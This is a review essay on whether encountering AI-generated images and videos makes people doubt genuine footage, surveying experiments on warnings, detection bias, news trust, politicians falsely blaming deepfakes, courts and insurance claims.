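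Harris argues that fakes weaken the evidence only from pictures that resemble them in some relevant way, just as a used-car dealer's lies give no one a reason to doubt a weather forecast. He admits that it is hard to say which resemblances are relevant. Fake footage of rabbits might count against real footage of rabbits, all home security footage, or everything from accounts the viewer doesn't know.

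He also favors the view that the threat comes from how likely people are to make fakes, rather than from the fakes that exist or people's ability to make them. The ability alone cannot be enough, since anyone can lie and people still learn from one another. On his account, fakes threaten political footage most, because people have strong motives to forge it, while pictures of everyday or private scenes should be relatively safe.

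That last prediction has not held up. Harris couldn't see what anyone would gain by faking people doing banal things, but platforms now pay for views, and an AI image of a dull kitchen became one of Facebook's most-viewed posts. By his reasoning, pleasant and ordinary scenes may now deserve more doubt than a news agency's photographs.

Harris's principle mostly concerns what people are entitled to believe, and viewers may not follow it. He accepts that seeing fakes of one kind could make someone sceptical of video in general. A social media feed encourages this general scepticism by showing the flood and the cat at the same size, one after the other, often with the source in small type. A name the viewer recognises has the opposite effect. Harris compares trusted channels to houses that parents know on Halloween, where their children can safely take sweets even if the stories about poisoned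 sweets are true.

The five views therefore part on questions that researchers can test:

- After seeing harmless-seeming fakes, do people doubt real pictures more, and does the doubt reach news photographs or stay with similar clips?
- Do people get better at telling real pictures from fakes, or do they only call more of everything fake?
- When somebody falsely calls a genuine recording AI-generated, does the existence of AI make the denial more believable, or would supporters have accepted any excuse?
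- Do people who have seen many harmless fakes check less and believe more of the next ones, or do they catch more of them?
- When people stop trusting how a picture looks, do they rely more on sources they know, or do they stop trying to find out?

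## Whether seeing fakes makes people doubt real pictures

People may doubt real pictures because they have seen fakes, because someone has warned them about fakes, or because they were already suspicious. Most experiments on AI and trust have tested warnings. In everyday life, people often encounter fakes and warnings together. Many people learned about the bouncing rabbits video from an article explaining that it was fake, and such an article serves as a warning even to readers who never saw the video.

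### Watching AI videos first

The most direct test so far is an experiment by Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*. They split 100 people into two groups. One group watched videos clearly labeled as AI-generated, and the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people.

The group that started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, less confidence in their own judgements, more "perceptual disruption" and a weaker sense of social connection. Because of the notice, deception can't explain the difference. If the result holds, even an honestly labelled clip of AI rabbits could make viewers warier of the next real clip.

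But 100 people is a small sample. With 50 in each group, a difference in averages is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.1, an experiment of this size would detect it less than one time in ten, and when it did, it would overstate the effect about fourfold. So the finding is better evidence that an effect exists than of its size.

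The design also can't separate suspicion bias from discernment. Every video in the second phase was authentic, so participants who had become better at spotting fakes couldn't show it, and any new doubt counted as a mistake. Some of that doubt was reasonable, because someone who has just watched a run of AI videos in a study has good grounds for expecting another. The notice may matter too. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, considers the opposite possibility, that labels on some images make unlabelled ones seem more authentic.

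Suspecting that a video is fake may also change how people watch it. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), researchers recorded people's eye movements as they watched real and AI-generated videos. Where people looked differed significantly depending on whether they believed AI had made the video, but not on whether it actually had. The researchers think that people who suspect a fake search the video for mistakes. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who happens to notice an odd shadow is more likely to call the video fake. If the researchers are right, suspicious viewers also search real videos for mistakes, and probably enjoy them less.

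In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, participants knew from the start that the videos were AI-generated. People usually find out about a harmless-seeming fake afterwards, if at all. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) studied what happens when people find out afterwards. They gave 951 people in Germany either an authentic news item or a deepfake, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They asked participants about the credibility of media before and after telling them which they had received.

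After people learned that they had seen a deepfake, they rated media as less credible, whatever the format, while the ratings of those who had seen an authentic item did not change. The experiment also affected people's confidence in their ability to tell real media from fake, even among those who had seen only authentic material. Being tested may be enough to make people less sure of that ability.

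This fits the worry some people expressed after falling for the rabbit video, that they would fall for scams too. But Weikmann and colleagues used news, where being fooled is more serious than with a pet video. They also asked the same people the same questions twice, and participants who had just learned that a researcher tricked them may have thought they were supposed to lower their ratings.

An older study, *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020), tested reactions to a 2018 deepfake of Barack Obama voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. People were more likely to feel uncertain about the video than to be misled by it, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. The researchers could assign people to see different versions of the video but couldn't assign them to feel uncertain, so existing distrust of social media might explain both the uncertainty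 and the lower trust. Vaccari and Chadwick later described a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share, but their experiment tested only the first step.

On Sora, doubt has spread from the AI-made videos to the people watching them. According to *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, users often wrote that they didn't believe other commenters were real. One was puzzled to find people discussing religion under an AI cat video. These comments are closer to the setting of harmless-seeming fakes than any of the experiments are, but they have no comparison group, and some of the commenters may well have been bots.

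### Being told that fakes exist

The effect of warnings is better documented, and researchers found it before most people had used an image generator. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments from 2020 in which half of the participants saw a short warning above a political video. The warning explained that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

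In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half a deepfake version. The share who thought the deepfake was fake was 24% without the warning and 35% with it, and the average answer moved from mild belief to near neutrality. But the warning also made people doubt the real recording, and participants couldn't tell the two versions apart whether or not they had been warned.

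The second experiment used only authentic footage, a clip from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. The 1,925 participants all knew which party he belonged to, so the promise was surprising. Those who saw the warning were more likely to think the clip was fake. The warning also changed which policies they associated with Romney, and they learned less from the clip.

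The warning sat directly above the clip people were judging, which is an unusually strong hint. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) separated the warning from what people judged. In November 2023, they showed 897 Canadian adults one of two videos, each about two minutes long, or no video. One video explained how someone could use ChatGPT and Midjourney to make a false news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. The other explained how to use the same tools to make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes.

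Participants then saw eight news items, each a headline with an image. Four were genuine and four were false and AI-made. Participants judged whether each event had ever happened, so an AI picture of a real event would have counted as true.

People who had watched the Putin video were more likely to call a news item false (odds ratio 1.16). Someone who would otherwise have called half the items false would call about 54% of them false after watching it. The increase was about the same for genuine and false news. Average discernment (d′) was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the Putin video, both close to guessing.

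The potato-car video is the closest thing in this research to a harmless fake. People who watched it also called slightly more items false than people who watched no video (odds ratio 1.11), but that difference could easily be due to chance, as could the difference between the two video groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning about playful AI is safer than learning about political AI, though people did react differently to the two videos. Most people who saw the Putin video said it had frightened them, and many wrote that they no longer knew what to believe. Most of those who saw the potato car said it had not made them think of anything in particular.

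Tulin and colleagues also conclude that even people who saw no video leaned slightly towards "fake", but their figures do not quite support that. The average lean (c) in this group was −0.07, with a margin of error that included zero. The whole sample leaned towards "fake", at −0.16, but two thirds of it had just watched a video about AI. The researchers had used a pilot test to avoid obviously true or false items, which helps to explain why nobody did well.

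Teaching people what to look for works better than telling them to worry. The course in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* improved analysts' ability to tell real from fake without making them much more suspicious. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games helped people spot political deepfakes. Most public warnings offer much less. Readers of a headline about a fake rabbit video learn that they can be fooled, but they rarely get any practice at spotting fakes.

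### A newspaper's quiz

The largest experiment tested whether doubt drives people away from the news. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily that employs one of the researchers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took an online quiz. About half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated, while the rest saw real pictures and had to name the countries they came from.

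The AI quiz was so hard that readers got only 28% of the questions right, close to the 25% they would have got by guessing among the four possible answers. Readers who took the quiz about countries got 88% right. Both quizzes took roughly four minutes.

Readers who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Their trust in news also fell, but by only about 0.1 standard deviations on an index that combined six outlets and platforms. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by 0.019 from an average of 2.91, which is equivalent to about one reader in fifty moving down one step.

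Those same readers then used the newspaper slightly more. In the three days after the quiz, their daily visits rose by 2.5% relative to the other group. After five months, the share who were still subscribers was 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, which Campante and colleagues describe as about a one-third drop in cancellations. These figures come from the roughly 6,000 quiz-takers whose answers the researchers could match with their browsing and subscription records.

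The researchers explain the result with a simple model. Every outlet describes the world with some error. AI fakes add an amount Δ to that error, but a trustworthy outlet can catch some of the fakes, so its error grows only by αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a newspaper's error is 1 and a social media feed's is 4. If Δ is 4 and α is 1/4, the newspaper's error rises to 2 and the feed's to 8. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less than before, but they have more reason to read it, because the gap between its error and the feed's has grown from 3 to 6.

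This supports Simon and Altay's prediction that people who doubt unknown accounts may turn to sources they consider authoritative. But 94% of the quiz-takers already subscribed to the newspaper. About three quarters of the extra visits came from heavy readers, who visited about 11 times a day. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, didn't visit more often. Doubt may lead people back to a source they already rely on without helping others find one.

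The AI quiz also combined several experiences, since readers saw fakes, learned that fakes are hard to spot and mostly failed a test. On a scale from 0 to 6, concern rose by 0.31 points among readers who found the quiz hard and by 0.08 among the rest. The researchers note that they did not assign difficulty at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also asked about trust in news outlets, so their results don't show whether a reader would now doubt a particular newspaper photograph.

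### How readily people call real pictures fake

*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* measured how suspicious people already are, without trying to change their suspicion. Its 1,800 participants judged political images drawn from a pool of 40 that had circulated on social media. Half of the pool was AI-generated, but participants called 58.83% of the images AI. They correctly identified 81.81% of the AI images but only 64.14% of the authentic ones.

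Like the imaginary viewer Ben, these participants could tell the images apart fairly well but tended to call them fake. They were especially likely to reject authentic photographs that conflicted with their party loyalties, so a general tendency to answer "fake" can also help people hold on to a political opinion. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking judged both AI and authentic images more accurately, while knowing more about generative AI mainly helped people catch the fakes.

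Results differ for other kinds of picture. The table shows discernment and lean (c), calculated from each study's overall percentages. A negative c means a lean towards "fake".

| Study | Material | Synthetic images called AI | Authentic images called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* | Political images | 82% | 36% | 1.27 | −0.27 |
| Elmas | Posts on r/RealOrAI | 80% | 33% | 1.27 | −0.20 |
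| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 85% | 14% | 2.09 | +0.02 |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Mixed scenes, before any examples | 42% | 22% | 0.56 | +0.48 |

People leaned towards "fake" with political images and on a forum devoted to catching fakes, but not with portraits. They leaned clearly towards "real" with the mixed scenes. Perhaps people are most suspicious where they expect somebody to be lying, which is roughly what Harris's principle about relevant resemblances recommends. This is only a suggestion, because the studies differ in many other ways, including the year and the image generators. It is consistent with Kim and Kim, who note that several earlier studies found a bias towards accepting material as authentic.

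Age seems to affect how well people tell real pictures from fakes more than how suspicious they are. Kim and colleagues found that people in their sixties were much worse than people in their twenties at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones, but neither group leaned towards answering "real" or "fake". An older person who mistakes an AI face for a photograph may see less difference between the two without being more trusting than a younger person.

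People's descriptions of their own suspicion can be misleading. At the end of the test in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, the researchers asked participants which answer they favoured when they couldn't decide. Of those who had judged everyday scenes, 70% said "AI", as did 89% of those who had judged more unusual scenes. The researchers call this a crisis of trust. Yet the second group had identified only 40% of the AI images, so they accepted most of the fakes as real. They either felt surer than they should have or chose "AI" less often when unsure than they said.

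### Half of readers and one real photograph

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California, from the news site The Conversation. Some saw it with the original news agency photograph, and others with a close copy that the researchers had made with the image generator DALL·E. Half of each group also saw a line beneath the picture that credited the photographer or stated that the image was AI-generated.

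Afterwards participants could ask for the site's weekly newsletter, and then answered yes or no to whether the picture was AI-generated.

| Picture | Line beneath it | Said it was AI | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | None | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph | Photographer's credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI copy | None | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI copy | AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI. But almost the same share said so of the unlabelled AI copy, and participants could not answer "don't know". We would expect similar results if people were guessing. Their ability to tell the two images apart was about zero, and they leaned slightly towards "real". The 47.2% figure therefore does not show that half of British readers reject genuine news photographs.

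The written lines made little difference. Even when "AI-generated image" appeared under the AI copy, only about half of those who saw it said afterwards that it was AI. People spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they weren't skipping the article, but many must have missed or forgotten the label.

The average effect on newsletter requests was also close to zero. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy, even when the picture was a real photograph. If this link is causal, an honest publisher can lose readers because of fakes that other people make.

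The distrust may also have caused the belief. A reader who disliked the article, or already distrusted the site, might have decided that its picture was probably fake. Adena and colleagues tried to deal with this by using only the change in belief caused by the AI label, which they had assigned at random. With this method, believing that the picture was AI still lowered the site's ratings, but the effect on newsletter requests was too uncertain to be useful. The method works only if the label affects people solely through what they believe about the picture, but at least one participant took it to mean that AI had written the whole article.

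In *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages*, a label also lowered the credibility of posts by invented campaign groups, but only among people far from the political centre.

The problem of guessing applies to detection tests in general, because asking whether an image is real can itself create suspicion. Tulin and colleagues draw on communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they hear until something makes them suspicious. They cite research finding that in everyday conversation people consider whether something is true, without prompting, less than 10% of the time. A person who calls a real image of a rabbit fake in a test might have scrolled past it without any doubt.

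### Whether suspicion is growing

For the period from May 2025 to April 2026, Elmas examined r/RealOrAI forum posts whose submitters already knew whether the item was real or AI. Over that period, members became more likely to call a real picture or clip AI. The odds of this mistake grew by about 16% a month, a trend that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). At that rate, a forum that misjudged 20% of real items at first would misjudge about 38% six months later.

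Members also became better at catching AI items, at nearly the same rate, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.056). The two trends largely cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not fall significantly (p = 0.22), although the paper's introduction describes it as declining. Members seem to have become more suspicious, but not much better or worse at telling real items from AI ones.

Another explanation is that the pictures changed. Members post these puzzles to test one another, and once everyone expects fakes, the best way to fool the others is to post a real photograph that looks fake. More such photographs would raise the error rate on real pictures even if members judged ordinary photographs exactly as before.

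The way members judge images could add to this suspicion. Of the comments that gave a reason, about 70% relied on what was visible or audible, such as lighting or anatomy, and only 4% traced the item to its source. When fakes had obvious flaws, a picture that looked right was probably real. As those flaws disappear, people who judge by appearance have less reason to accept any picture, while someone who finds the original photographer can still be sure.

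Surveys find that people are worried, but few cover pictures. *A system under strain* (Full Fact, 2026) reports a YouGov poll of British adults from the end of March 2026. Eighty percent were concerned about political misinformation, and only 3% felt very confident that they could tell genuine political information online from fake. Government department websites were the only institutions in the poll whose information more people trusted than distrusted. Social media platforms did worst, with 8% trusting them and 88% distrusting them.

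Nearly half of those who were concerned said that misinformation had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year. They were judging the cause themselves, and many other things lower people's trust in politicians. In the same poll, 20% trusted AI tools to give accurate information, compared with 9% for political parties, which is hard to attribute to a general fear of AI.

Adena and colleagues cite Reuters Institute research finding that trust in news has declined in many countries, including the United Kingdom, since 2015. Convincing AI pictures became widely available only several years later, so they may have added to the decline but did not start it.

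A survey also records concern at one moment, and a four-minute quiz was enough to raise it among the Süddeutsche Zeitung's readers. The extra visits to the newspaper were clear in the first five days, but by the third week they were too small to distinguish from chance. In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people to look for longer-run effects, and found no difference in concern or trust between those who had taken the AI quiz and the others. That survey was large enough to rule out a rise in concern as big as the original one, but for most of the outlets it could have missed a fall in trust as small as the original one.

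The difference in subscriptions, however, was still there after five months. A reader may forget why she was worried and keep the subscription anyway.

### The cost of doubting everything

Suspicion takes effort even when it is accurate. Cuihua Shen, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, told the university's *Letters and Science* magazine that "seeing is believing" used to save people from questioning every picture. She thinks making scepticism the default is inefficient because it places the work on individuals. She compares AI slop and misinformation to pollution in a reservoir, where a few people can spoil the water for everyone and each household then has to filter its own.

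In the Northwestern and Utrecht test, looking at an image for ten seconds instead of one raised the share of synthetic images that people caught by eight percentage points. To estimate roughly how much work checking takes, suppose someone sees 300 pictures a day, of which 30 are synthetic. Looking at each for nine more seconds would take them 45 minutes, and they would catch two or three more fakes. That is a poor use of their time if the fakes are harmless pictures of rabbits.

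People could save most of the time they spend checking pictures by examining only the ones that matter, such as a video asking for donations. But they have to decide which pictures matter before examining them, and a harmless-seeming fake gives them no reason to stop and check. Shen argues that platforms and governments should reduce the fakes at their source. She teaches media literacy but considers it insufficient. Her argument is about who should have to deal with the fakes, and she did not measure how much time people spend checking pictures.

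### Cute and funny images

None of the experiments compared charming fakes with serious ones, so the evidence on bouncing rabbits is indirect. Ternovski and colleagues used speeches by politicians, and the German newspaper's quiz used news-style pictures. The potato-car video was playful, but it explained how people make AI content and was not meant to fool anyone. Sarfraz and colleagues included nature footage, but tested how well viewers recognised it, not whether earlier fakes had made them suspicious.

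Harmless fakes might cause less doubt than political ones because they are less frightening. Or they might cause more, because people see many of them and feel a small sense of failure each time they learn they were fooled. Participants in experiments usually see a fake or a warning only once, but repeated exposure could make people steadily more suspicious, or they could get used to being fooled and stop minding.

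To test this, researchers could show one group convincing fake animal clips over several weeks and then reveal that AI had made them, while a second group watched real animal clips. Both groups would then judge a mixture of real and synthetic animal clips and news photographs. If the first group called more real animal clips fake, but not more news photographs, its doubt would be limited to similar pictures. If that group also caught more of the synthetic clips, the researchers could calculate how much of the change came from suspicion and how much from skill at spotting fakes. Repeating the test a month later would show whether the doubt had lasted.

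## Whether liars gain from the doubt

Falsely calling real evidence fake helps a guilty person only if the audience thinks better of them afterwards, and detection tests don't measure that. To measure it, researchers have to show people true evidence against someone, have that person call it fake, and compare the audience's opinion of them with its opinion when the person stays silent or apologises.

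In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) describe two ways a politician could benefit from falsely calling real evidence fake. The first is to make the facts seem uncertain. Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, responded to an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." A voter who hears such a claim may decide she can't know what happened and stop holding it against the politician. Schiff and colleagues expected this to work best on people without strong party loyalties.

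The other way is to rally supporters against an enemy. In 2017 experts authenticated tapes on which Jim Fouts, then mayor of Warren, Michigan, insulted women and Black people. Fouts called the tapes phony and accused his opponents of releasing them to distract from his work. Such a claim gives supporters a reason to stay loyal without examining the tapes. Schiff and colleagues expected this to work best on members of the politician's own party.

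### Five experiments on politicians

Between February 2021 and November 2022 they tested both claims in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. They registered their plans in advance but departed from some of them. The experiments used real scandals in which two Democrats and two Republicans had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. None of the four still held or sought office.

Some participants watched the video, and others read a version based on its transcript. Participants in both groups then saw either no reply from the politician or one written by the researchers, which called the story false or the video a deepfake. They rated how much they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

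Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| How people learned of the scandal | Politician's claim | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Text | Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video | Nobody can know what is true | No clear gain | No clear gain |
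| Video | Opponents are behind it | No clear gain | +0.14 |

The gains against text are large for a single short statement. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44% of the people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either claim.

Blaming opponents and claiming uncertainty did not work on different groups, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 in the other party. Claiming uncertainty moved independents no more than it moved the politician's own party. These results count against Simon, Altay and Mercier's emphasis on partisanship, at least for scandals people read about. The gains among opponents may not win votes, though, because the typical opponent only moved from strongly disagreeing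 that they would support the politician to disagreeing.

The video results are less certain than the text results. Each group in the February 2021 experiment had roughly 400 people, so the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting an increase in support of 0.14 standard deviations. But if none of the claims worked against video, there was about a 19% chance that at least one of the four comparisons would look statistically significant. The evidence that denial works less well against video than against text is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't work against video at all.

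The replies also differed. A politician answering a written report only had to deny the story, while one answering a video had to suggest that someone had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake. That difference may explain some of video's apparent strength.

### Support without disbelief

Chesney and Citron's idea implies that the lie works by making people doubt the evidence. Schiff and colleagues found little sign of this in three experiments, where support for the politician rose but belief in the scandal did not clearly fall. In the last experiment, they asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. Of the people who saw no reply, 44% believed the politician had, compared with 36% after the claim of uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents.

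The clearer question may simply have worked better. But a politician could also gain from people who still believe the scandal, for instance by looking strong or seeming to share those people's dislike of the press. Trust in the media did not fall compared with when the politician stayed silent, but it was already low. Only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups agreed that they trusted the media.

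The October 2021 experiment compared the claim of uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention fakes. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than the plain denial by only 0.06, which could be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that talking about fakes works better than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues note that the current climate may have made plain denials more believable too.

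Both kinds of denial left people with slightly lower trust in the media than the apology did. The apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press got the story right, so the denials did not necessarily lower it.

A fact-check may cancel the gain. In one experiment, the claim of uncertainty raised support by a barely significant 0.08 standard deviations, and adding a statement that rejected the claim nearly eliminated the gain. The politician's reply also appeared immediately after the scandal, whereas real politicians often respond later, when people have already made up their minds.

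### Whether video still resists denial

All five experiments took place before people could easily generate convincing video from a written description. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. This may explain why blaming opponents worked against video only in the later experiment. But that experiment also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably stronger.

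Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) ran a newer test in Germany in early 2024, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. Their 182 participants watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring during a speech. The researchers told them that people were claiming the politician was drunk, then had them read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

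| Politician and statement | Leadership ability (1 to 7) | Belief that the video was manipulated (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Phelan, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Comey, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |
| Comey, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |

The false claim raised leadership ratings by about one standard deviation. That is roughly ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found for text. Grohmann and colleagues conclude that the liar's dividend extends to video. They suggest that the earlier experiments missed it partly because many participants already knew the videos, and people tend to believe what they have seen before.

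However, the comparison with an apology inflates the effect. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work admits to it, so their ratings should fall whether or not deepfakes exist. A politician who said nothing would have been a fairer comparison. The claim did make people more likely to think the video was manipulated, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may come from the ratings that politicians lost by confessing.

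The most worrying figure in the table is for Phelan's supposed apology. Although the apology accepted that the footage was real, participants on average rated the footage at the midpoint between "not technically manipulated" and "technically manipulated". They were mostly students listening to speech in a foreign language, and the researchers had just defined deepfakes for them, so the figure may overstate how much people would ordinarily doubt such footage. The experiment found no effect on trust in the media, but it was large enough to detect only a fairly large effect.

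People may doubt a video even before the politician in it calls it fake. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed politicians from their own party in a scandal. A politician who calls such a video fake only has to confirm what supporters already suspect.

Video evidence probably does less to counter false denials now than it did in 2021, but these experiments used different countries, scandals and comparisons. Repeating the 2021 design with current participants, and including a condition in which the politician doesn't respond, would show how much has changed.

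### When the person shown blames AI

The clearest recent case of a leader wrongly blaming AI concerned a minor incident. On 1 September 2025, a video spread showing someone tossing a black bag and a long white object out of an upstairs White House window. An official told TIME that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance while the president was away. Newsday reported that hours after the White House gave that explanation to several news outlets, Donald Trump blamed the video on AI and said the windows were heavy and sealed shut. The White House did not respond to a question about the contradiction.

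Trump had spent the weekend at his golf club and may not have known about the contractor, so his denial was wrong but not necessarily a lie. He gained little from it, since nobody had accused him of anything. He then described the liar's dividend himself, remarking that if something really bad happened he might "have to just blame AI" (Smith, 2025, *Trump says the video of garbage bags*).

After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images of them. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that he didn't say which images. The violence was real and fabricated pictures were circulating, so he may have been right about some images. But nobody can check an accusation without knowing which images it refers to, and it could make people doubt genuine ones as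 well.

### When the public rejects real footage

In March 2026, during the war between Israel and Iran, doubt about real footage worked against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Rumours spread that an Iranian strike had killed or injured him, helped by a screenshot of a supposed post from his office that no news organisation reported as genuine. People also claimed that footage of his press conference on 12 March showed him with six fingers, as extra fingers are a common fault in older AI images. One post making this claim on X attracted nearly five million views, according to Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* (2026). The extra finger was a trick of the light, and Tuquero (2026) rejected the claim in *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*.

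On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, joking about the rumours and holding up both hands to show five fingers on each. The next day he posted another of himself chatting and posing for pictures with people outside. PolitiFact reported that some people still doubted the videos. BOOM (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, judged that the café video had backfired. Viewers now complained about the lighting and the way he moved. The café then confirmed that he had been there, according to International Business Times UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* (2026).

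The five fingers didn't prove that the video was real, because current generators usually draw hands correctly, though an extra finger would still suggest a fake. The café's statement was better evidence because it didn't depend on how the video looked. This supports Habgood-Coote's argument that people can check testimony against other testimony, although many people who saw the clip probably never saw the statement.

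Netanyahu gained nothing from this doubt, and his government had to keep producing evidence that he was alive. The doubt had some basis, because researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had found the previous autumn that an Israeli-backed campaign was using AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), its researcher Alberto Fittarelli said the risk "cuts both ways".

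The old law of rumour predicts that wartime rumours about a leader's death will spread because they are important and hard to check. A less serious case shows that disbelief can also come from the system meant to correct fakes. In 2025 the actor Mel Gibson criticised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, on video. A Community Note on X later called the recording fake. Lead Stories ran the original through six detection tools, all of which classified it as real, and found that the media had reported his remarks at the time (*Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake*, 2026).

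Counting every such episode as a liar's dividend would exaggerate how often liars gain. In September 2025, Trump faced this kind of doubt himself when a glitch in one of his videos set off claims that it was a deepfake, according to EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* (2025). The public suspicion that can help a guilty politician escape blame can also prevent an innocent one from proving something true.

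### Courts

Lawyers in the United States have tried the same excuse, and judges have mostly rejected it. *The End of Reality?* (Kellner, 2025) lists two criminal prosecutions, of Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, in which the defence argued that evidence could be a deepfake. The court admitted the video in Doolin's case. Tesla's lawyers suggested that a video of statements by the company's chief might be a deepfake when the family of a man who died in a crash while using his car's self-driving feature sued. The attempt failed in 2023, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025).

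Deepfake challenges are rare in court. In a January 2026 survey by a committee that advises on evidence rules for the federal courts, 98% of the more than 900 judges who replied had never encountered one. According to Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told students that courts have found unsupported suggestions of fakery ridiculous. She thinks existing rules are enough, because courts have dealt with faked photographs since the 1860s.

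The excuse is also older than deepfakes. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) compares it to the "Trojan Horse" defence, in which a defendant blames malicious software for files on their computer. It also notes that Scottish criminal law requires a second independent source for crucial facts. Doubts about one recording should matter less where prosecutors already need other evidence.

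Rulings show whether a judge let the jury see a recording, but not how much weight jurors gave it after hearing that it might be fake. A researcher quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder fears that if lawyers keep saying recordings might be fake, jurors will give little or no weight to genuine ones.

Calling real evidence fake can help a liar even when the claim fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) considers the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection. A commander who calls a recording of his orders a voice clone may delay the trial and force the other side to pay for experts, even if the judges never believe him. Raising the objection takes almost no effort, but checking a recording properly can require the original file, the device and laboratory analysis.

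Dashti proposes that anyone who wants a closer check of a recording should have to give a specific reason for doubting it. The accused would not have to prove that the recording was fake, since the court's founding treaty forbids placing the burden of proof on them. Arguing that any video might be AI-generated would not be enough, but a poorly funded defendant with a good reason could still get a check.

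### Receipts and damaged goods

Most disputes never reach a judge. When a customer sends a shop a picture of a broken lamp, or a tenant sends an insurer a picture of storm damage, someone without forensic training decides whether to believe it. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested how well ordinary people judge such pictures. They collected 200 real photographs from ten categories, such as car damage and spoiled food, and used six image generators to imitate each one. Then 136 adults each judged ten real and ten synthetic images.

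They judged 64.8% of the images correctly (d′ = 0.76) and called 35.8% of the real photographs fake. Overall they didn't lean towards either answer (c = −0.02), but they called 51.3% of real receipts fake, compared with 27.5% of real pictures of product defects. For receipts, c was −0.29, the same lean towards "fake" as the imaginary viewer Ben's.

In their written explanations, some participants mistook signs of a real object for errors by an AI model. One rejected a real receipt because it was "warped, not a clean rectangle", and others objected to creases, though thermal paper creases and curls. Tan and colleagues conclude that telling people to look for strange text would not help, because they already do. People would need practice with real photographs that look odd.

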